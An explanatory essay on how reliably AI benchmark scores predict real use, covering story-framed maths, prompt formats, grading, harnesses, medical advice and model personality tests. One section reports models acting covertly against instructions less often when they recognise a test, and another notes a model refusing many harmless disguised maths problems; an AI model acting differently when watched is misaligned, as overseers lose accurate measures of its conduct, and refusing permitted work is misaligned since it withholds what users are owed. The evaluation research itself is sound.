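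A story can also make a problem harder by obscuring which calculation it requires. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called ContextMATH. Its problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and the harder part of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. A language model turned each problem into a story, and three experts with experience of competition mathematics checked that the mathematics was the same. One AIME problem asks about three whole numbers of at most 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the story, the numbers become the outputs of three components in an energy system, and no output may exceed 729 (3⁶) units.

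The researchers also wrote a harder version of each AIME problem that hides some of the conditions in small sub-problems. For example, the harder version might give the number of different pairs that the indicator lights form (300) instead of the number of lights (25). The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the strongest models among the 61 tested.

| Model | 2024: original | 2024: story | 2024: sub-problems | 2025: original | 2025: story | 2025: sub-problems |
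|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |

On average, the 15 proprietary models lost 13 points on the stories and 20 on the sub-problems, while the 46 open-source models lost 13 and 34 points respectively. Concrete situations did little or no harm to the performance of the children in Delhi, but those situations were short and familiar. The stories given to the models averaged 133 words and surrounded the numbers with details of invented machinery.

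Each year's exam has only 30 problems, and the proprietary models attempted each one once, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. GPT-5's fall from 90.0% to 83.3% on the 2024 stories is a difference of two problems. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size for any one model. On the 2025 exam, all 15 proprietary models did worse on the stories than on the originals. When Cao and colleagues wrote two more sets of stories for the 2024 exam, GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over the three sets, close to its first result.

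The sub-problem version is weaker evidence about the effect of context, because the model must also work out the number of lights from the number of pairs, which gives it another chance to make a mistake. It is also not always equivalent to the original. In the published example, the drones that replace the three numbers must take a number of steps "below" a threshold of 729, but the original allows 729 itself, so a model that read the sentence literally would get a different answer and be marked wrong. The story version has neither problem in that example, so it is the fairer test of whether subject matter alone affects performance.

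Leaked questions probably inflated scores on GSM8K, and they could also explain part of the drop, since a story would disguise a problem that the model remembered. But the proprietary models' scores fell at least as far on the 2025 problems as on the 2024 ones, even though the 2025 problems had less time to spread online. This is some evidence against leaks as the main cause. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, may do better.

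To find the cause of the errors, Cao and colleagues examined problems that a model solved in the original form but missed in a new one. They used GPT-5 to classify these errors for three models, and it attributed roughly 80% to *formulation*, the step of turning the story into mathematics. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 failed to infer from a gear's limit of six rotations per minute that one rotation must take at least ten seconds. The 80% is an estimate, since it relies on a language model's judgements.

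A separate test asked models to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly. It solved 82.7% of those, so understanding the story was not its only difficulty. GPT-5's results only weakly support Cao and colleagues' claim that correct formulation is a prerequisite for success, because its formulations were correct for 85.6% of the problems it solved, hardly more than the 81.4% overall. The difference was larger for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, at 79.2% against 61.6%.

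Training on stories helps a model solve them. A version of Qwen3-14B trained on ordinary mathematics problems solved 50.4% of the 2024 originals and 39.0% of the stories. After training on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories, it solved 56.5% and 52.5%, so the gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 4. People's skills also transfer between similar tasks. Because the gap depends on training, its size may change from one version of a model to the next.

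### Wording, format and grading

Prompt templates involve many choices that should not matter, such as whether to write "Answer:" or "ANSWER:", or whether to separate two fields with a line break or a vertical bar. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating equivalent templates and tried ten on each of 53 tasks. They measured the *spread*, the difference between a model's accuracy with the best and the worst template. The median spread was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, the spread reached 76 points on one task. A template that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one template, there was about a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points with a different template.

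These findings made prompt sensitivity a standard concern, and a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats it as well documented. But Sclar and colleagues used strict automatic grading. Their main method took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, without using any written answer. A chat model that would begin "The correct answer is" may give every allowed answer a tiny probability, and the most probable of them may not be the one it would have written. The other method checked whether the output began with the exact expected answer.

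Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the sensitivity came from such grading. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. They graded most of the answers both with the usual automatic rules and with a language model that had the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the automatic rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average was about 90%. Rankings of four open-source models also became more consistent across templates, and their average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

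Rule-based grading can work well if the rules are good enough. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave rankings about as stable as those from their language-model judge. Human annotators mostly agreed with that judge, and a judge from a different company produced nearly the same scores, which suggests that it was not too lenient.

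The reply does not cover every change of wording, because the 12 templates varied only the instructions and answer format, not the questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions themselves by adding typos, merging words, inserting irrelevant remarks or paraphrasing. It also tested newer models and used the worst result within each type of change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

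Those losses are probably somewhat larger than the typical effect. Choosing the worst of several results favours those that were low by chance, and each version of a question ran only once. GPT-5 also used its minimal reasoning setting, so its results may not apply to the way people use it for hard questions.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into two *variance components*. One is variation between questions, because some are harder than others. The other is variation within questions, when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. For some models, variation within questions made up as much as half of the total. They note that this is an upper bound on the effect of wording, since with a single run some answers would have changed even if the wording had not.

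Recent work still has grading problems. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, paraphrased 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and found that the accuracy of six models fell by 5 points on average. But they recorded DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, at 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It seems much more likely that the grading failed to detect its correct answers than that the model could answer almost none of the questions, so the comparison between original and paraphrased questions is hard to trust.

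*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test for models that reason at length. It disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word, writing the text in a zigzag or interleaving it with another problem, and included instructions for undoing the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Among the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy fell by as much as 54% on average and by up to 100% on some disguises.

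The third proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused many of the disguised problems. Its score therefore partly reflects its tendency to decline odd-looking requests, and is a weaker measure of its mathematical ability. A fall in the open-weight models' scores is also hard to interpret, because undoing a disguise takes work and Golikov and colleagues counted answers longer than 32,000 tokens as wrong.

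They avoided that difficulty in a second experiment by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models did worse on a problem after solving others, while the proprietary models were less affected. The open-weight models' own earlier reasoning acted as a distraction, much as the conversation about other questions did for gpt-5.4.

### What remains after allowing for grading and chance

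With better grading, the largest effects of formatting disappear, but smaller changes on individual questions remain. Human annotators in the study by Hua and colleagues graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27% the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. These mixed results occurred on 14% of the questions from ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely changed, and on 48% of those from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

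Hua and colleagues present these figures as a sign of stability, and the averages are stable. But changing the template changed many individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the totals stayed much the same. Chance between runs can explain only a little of this disagreement, because the software always chose the most likely token.

Sampling noise does not account for the results with nonsense text either. Besides subtracting a noise estimate, Zhang and colleagues used half of each model's attempts to pick the worst 10% of questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck on a question in the first half could not inflate the result. On the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, gpt-5.5 still lost 12.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 18.4) and Mistral-Large-3 lost 51.8. A language model graded these answers by their meaning, so rigid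 matching does not explain the losses.

For the open-source models, which attempted every problem 16 times, the effect of stories is also unlikely to be due to noise or bad grading. Qwen3-32B's average fell from 81.2% on the 2024 originals to 67.9% on the stories. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a program can grade with little risk of error. But there were only 30 problems, so the repeated attempts don't show how the model would do on others.

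For a strong model that reasons before answering, a carefully graded average predicts fairly well its average on the same questions in another format or with some irrelevant text around them. The prediction is less reliable when the mathematics is hidden in a story. The average is also a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular question right in a particular context, which can matter more to someone who relies on a single answer. Asking again may not help, since most of the answers to question 1 in the invented benchmark are wrong when the nonsense is included.

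Sclar and colleagues recommended that evaluators report a range of scores over several formats instead of a single score. The range shows when the average depends on the format, but it can miss changes on individual questions. In the invented benchmark, the score is the same with and without the nonsense, so the range would be zero.

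## Does a test result carry over to other setups and to real use?

Prompt format is only one part of a test's setup, and a model's users may choose the other parts differently from the evaluator. They will also have conversations with the model, which most benchmarks don't test.

### Prompts, agent software and providers

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, goes through these choices one at a time. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond. Even for these 198 multiple-choice science questions, four software libraries give models different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

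When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, with several prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, which The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* leaves out when it cites the range as a sign that results depend on configuration. Six points on this benchmark is about 12 questions, and Epoch AI saw scores vary about as much with a single implementation. Prompt and temperature seem to matter little for a modern reasoning model on short exam questions, which fits what Hua and colleagues found about formatting.

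The agent software, or scaffold, matters more. It determines which tools a model can use and what instructions it receives. On SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix real bugs in software projects, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15.

The largest differences came from providers. Epoch AI sent the GPQA-Diamond questions to the open-weight model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart, the model scored around 80% with two of them and below 40% with two others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. The lowest scores therefore reflect the service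 more than the model, although customers of those providers would face the same failures.

Some of these differences are faults, such as a provider cutting answers off below its advertised limit or a connection losing the user's reasoning setting. One provider of gpt-oss lost this setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Test environments can be faulty too. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because a misconfigured environment contained the projects' later history, from which it could copy the fixes. An evaluator who finds a fault should repair it and rerun the test.

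Other differences are legitimate choices. There is no correct temperature, scaffold or number of attempts, so two careful evaluators can get different scores without either making a mistake. The programming interface is also a legitimate choice, because a customer can reasonably use either the developer's own or the standard one. MiniMax, a model developer, reports that its model scores 23 points higher with the company's own interface than with the standard one on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user. The company has an interest in that figure.

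Even legitimate choices about how to run a test make scores hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post on how developers report their results, says that only two scores in the SWE-bench Verified table Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 were comparable with each other, and both were for earlier Anthropic models. OpenAI also changed how it ran AIME between two models, from a majority vote over 64 answers to a vote over 8.

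An evaluator can avoid such problems by fixing one setup and publishing it. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines several of its tests, and runs every model at its default temperature with no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator can place before a conversation). But a shared setup may suit some models better than others. For tests of agents, Epoch AI therefore recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and a leading commercial product for measuring the most that current systems can do.

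### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether a model finishes and on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all figures are percentages).

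| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

News reports quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, which are the best results in each column and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum level and 45 at the high level. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

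The harnesses differ in what earlier information the model can use. The Standard harness keeps the notes Astra saves, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the official harness, Sol could see a record of its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own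 runs with Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize will now publish results from both harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

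It is less clear that the Standard harness makes the comparison fair. OpenAI trains its models to rely on seeing their earlier reasoning, which this harness removes. A model trained to keep thorough visible notes would presumably lose less. Rankings in the Standard harness may therefore partly reflect how well each model performs without its usual memory. ARC Prize would not regard this as a defect, since it thinks a truly general AI should solve the games under these conditions. But a developer who plans to use the memory features has more reason to use the scores in the other column.

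Other companies' models also gain from a suitable harness. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, where the model could run code and wrote its own map readers and route planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Even a nearly perfect score in any of these harnesses is limited evidence about office work or research, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

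Sometimes nobody outside the company can use the tested setup. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark as 5.5%, and later as 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell for Sol, so customers could not have obtained it, though it may still be a good measure of what the model can do.

### Medical advice in the hands of the public

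A harness behaves in much the same way every time, but people differ in what they tell a model and in what they do with its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in a randomised experiment on medical advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a patient with symptoms and asked them to respond as if they were that patient at home.

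Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Three groups of participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

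The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

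The drop from 94.9% to less than 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists were more likely to count, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Comparing the chosen courses of action is fairer because every response contained exactly one. That gap averages roughly 12 points or more, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

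In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their results when given the full scenario. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

The second loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

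Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Simulated patients also predicted real participants' results poorly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their success at this on a given scenario was unrelated to that of the real participants, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. Their behaviour was also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients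 chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms or state its main suggestion more clearly, and either would help. Better medical knowledge alone would help less, because the models could already identify most of the relevant conditions. The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms. Someone who is ill can notice and report things that no written scenario mentions, but may be frightened or in pain. The study gives good evidence that exam scores did not predict how useful these three models were to the public, but it does not show how large the gap between scores and usefulness is today.

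### Instructions spread over a conversation

A model can also do worse in conversation even when the user eventually supplies everything it needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in later messages.

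A model that answers as soon as it is told that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 will say three hours. If it is then told that 8 melt every hour, it should change its answer to five, since only 12 are left from each hour's work. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely too heavily on it.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers also gave each model all the pieces at once, as a list, to check that the rewriting itself did not lower scores. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

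| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces of an instruction arrived one at a time. When the pieces arrived together as a list, scores stayed at about 95% of their original level, so rewording explains little of the loss. The test was lenient in one respect, because a model could answer after any message and succeeded if one of its answers was right. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Results also varied far more between runs of the same instruction when the pieces arrived one at a time.

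Forgetting the earlier messages is only part of the problem. In a further experiment, the simulated user listed every piece again in a final message. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list without the preceding conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the interaction instead. They divide success into working out what the user wants and then doing it. If a model understands 70% of requests and correctly carries out 90% of those it understands, it succeeds on 63%, even though its ability to do the task has not changed. They also point out that the simulated users are passive. A real person told "three hours" might object that snowballs melt, but the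 simulated user just supplies the next piece of information, and the model may take the lack of objection as approval.

This is a fair criticism of the simulation. Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. But in the test they are discussing, the user reveals everything by the end unless the model succeeds sooner. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also provides direct evidence against their claim. It describes training models that receive an instruction in parts to match, by the end of the conversation, the answers they give when they receive it all at once. This closed much of the gap for five models, although the tests contained only around 100 instructions per task.

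Newer models have improved a little without special training of this kind. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Laban suspects that losses are larger in real use because people change their minds during a conversation. But people also correct mistakes, and the medical study gives reason to doubt that simulated users are a reliable substitute for real ones. So although the 33% loss is evidence of a real weakness in the models, it is a poor estimate of how often users will encounter that weakness.

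Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how well they handle dialogue. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momente, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models on two standard benchmarks and on word and picture games that require several exchanges. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, had similar benchmark scores but very different results on several of the games. These models are now old and did not reason step by step, so newer models may not show the same differences. The study still shows why a customer choosing a conversational assistant should compare the candidates in conversation.

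### When a model recognises a test

A test can also fail to predict real use because the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. One way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial or that someone may be checking its behaviour, but this misses any recognition the model does not write down. Another is to show the model records of tests and real use and ask which are which, but this shows only that the model can tell them apart when asked, not that it does so unprompted.

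In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A single run cannot show how common such a rise is. The two organisations also found that models acted covertly against their instructions less often when they treated the situation as a test in their reasoning than when they did not, which is evidence that awareness affects behaviour.

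The size of this distortion depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 20.6% of test conversations, it will misbehave in about 4.2% of them overall, not far below the 5% rate in real use. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be only 1.4%. Running more test conversations of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

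## Do AI systems have stable traits?

It is hard to describe a model as "safe" or "unsafe" if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Describing people by their traits raises a similar problem, which psychologists have debated since the 1920s. A word such as "honest" is useful only if behaviour in one situation is evidence about behaviour in another.

### The debate about people

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody would find out. Children who were dishonest in one setting were only a little more likely than others to be dishonest in a different one. Walter Mischel extended the point to many other traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), where he argued that the correlation between people's behaviour in two different situations seldom rose much above 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no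 relation and 1 a perfect one.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single occasion is as unreliable as a single exam question, and that averages over many occasions are stable. A standard formula from test theory shows how both men could be right. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r*, then averages over two separate sets of *k* occasions correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

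With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20, this gives 4/4.8, or about 0.83. So the average can be very stable even when behaviour on single occasions is only weakly correlated. But under the same assumptions, the average over 20 occasions correlates at only about 0.41 with behaviour on the next single occasion, so it predicts that behaviour much less well than it predicts another long-run average.

In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality is a system in which different situations set off different thoughts, feelings and actions. Each person has a stable pattern of behaving one way in one kind of situation and another way in another, called an *if-then signature*. An average leaves out this pattern, as the example of two invented children at a summer camp shows. The figures are the percentage of encounters in which each child shouts at someone.

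| | Teased by another child | Warned by an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Ben | 10 | 60 | 35 |

The two children are equally "aggressive" on average, and watching them for longer would only make the figure of 35 more precise. To reduce the shouting, a camp leader would need to protect Ada from teasing and change how adults correct Ben.

One can write the behaviour of person *p* in situation *s* as a sum:

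*x*ₚₛ = *μ* + *a*ₚ + *c*ₛ + *g*ₚₛ + *e*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ₚ is how far the person's average is above or below *μ*, *c*ₛ is the situation's effect on everyone, *g*ₚₛ is the effect specific to this person in this situation, and *e* is chance. A trait word refers to *a*ₚ, and a signature is the pattern of *g*ₚₛ. If every child shouts more when teased, that increase is part of *c*ₛ, and we learn nothing from it about any particular child. In the example, *a*ₚ is zero for both children and *g*ₚₛ is plus or minus 25.

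A researcher has to find the same *g*ₚₛ twice to show that signatures exist, because a pattern that appears once may be due to chance. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) looked for repeated patterns among children at a summer camp. Observers recorded how each child behaved in recurring situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. The researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation, then checked whether the resulting pattern on one set of occasions matched the pattern on another. For verbal aggression in particular, many children's patterns partly repeated.

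### Questionnaires for language models

Most research on the traits of language models uses questionnaires written for people. The most common ones measure the *Big Five*: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The model rates how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe it, typically from 1 to 5.

Questionnaire scores looked reliable in early studies. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied the instructions, the wording of the statements, the language, and the labels and order of the answers. Across 2,500 data points from GPT-3.5-Turbo, it reported satisfactory reliability. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the same model's scores also stayed stable when researchers repeated the questionnaire every two weeks for about four months. *Humanizing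 LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that when Serapio-García and colleagues tested questionnaires on Google's PaLM models, reliability improved as Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

Other tests found less evidence of stable traits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models the same scales repeatedly and in reworded versions, and the models' scores varied more than the people's. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Answers to repeated questionnaires contained stable information about which model was answering, but a profile obtained in one language was less useful for recognising the model in another.

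Repeatable answers do not show that a questionnaire measures a trait. A respondent who picks 4 for every statement is perfectly consistent and has revealed nothing about their personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used statements with opposite meanings to separate a trait from this kind of habit. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. They treat each answer on the five-point scale as

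answer = 3 + *k*(*θ* − 3) + *b* + noise

where *θ* is the trait, *b* is a bias towards high or low answers whatever the statement means, and *k* is +1 for the first kind of statement and −1 for the second. Leaving out noise, the average answer is *F* = *θ* + *b* to the first kind and *R* = 6 − *θ* + *b* to the second. It follows that *θ* = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3. A person who answers 4 to the worrying statements and 2 to the calm ones has *θ* = 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has *θ* = 3, exactly the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire that contained only the worrying statements would give both of them the same neuroticism score.

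The same equations give a test of whether the members of a group differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation between *F* and *R* is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the Big Five ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 language models. Meyer and colleagues estimated that bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Five of the models answered all 300 statements with the same number.

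This finding undermines most comparisons in which one model seems more neurotic or more agreeable than another, though it is weaker for the models that people mainly use. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-source ones with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The correlations were also positive for the ten proprietary models, but smaller. The typical bias of these ten was no larger than the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also forced the open-source models to choose from the permitted answers, and a chat model might have answered differently if it could write freely. The claim in their title is fair as applied to the questionnaires. They go a little too far in also claiming that the profiles are not properties of the models at all, because a habit of choosing high numbers is itself a property of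 a model, though not the trait that the questionnaire is meant to measure.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Bias matters less if the scores still predict what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* with 12 models that had completed the final stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In a separate comparison with six models that lacked this training, the trained models' answers to Big Five questionnaires varied 40% less, and conscientious answers went together with answers that suggest self-control, as they do in people.

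The behavioural tasks came from psychology. One measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of one's own judgement. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

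Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. Links matched the human direction somewhat more often in larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the last figure was clearly above chance.

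These results are less directly comparable with research on people than they appear. Research on people asks whether agreeable *individuals* behave differently from disagreeable ones. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, using variation between prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. This is like asking whether one person behaves more agreeably on days when they rate themselves as more agreeable. A language model with a very steady trait would vary little, so its answers and behaviour would show little correlation even if the trait governed everything it did. The experiment with instructions avoids this problem because the instructions changed the model's answers a great deal but hardly changed its behaviour.

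A model's behaviour can also change within a conversation without a matching change in its self-reports. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters over many turns and measured them by self-report questionnaire and by observer ratings of how strongly the character came through. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports for strongly marked characters changed by 0.2 points on average, while the observer ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt had described the character.

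### Personality after a divorce

The sources discussed so far mostly varied the questionnaire, whereas Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the situation in *PTCBENCH*. They gave language models a Big Five questionnaire, then repeated it after telling the model that it was in one of 12 situations. These were either locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or life events, such as getting married or losing a job. When told it was going through a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales that run up to 60.

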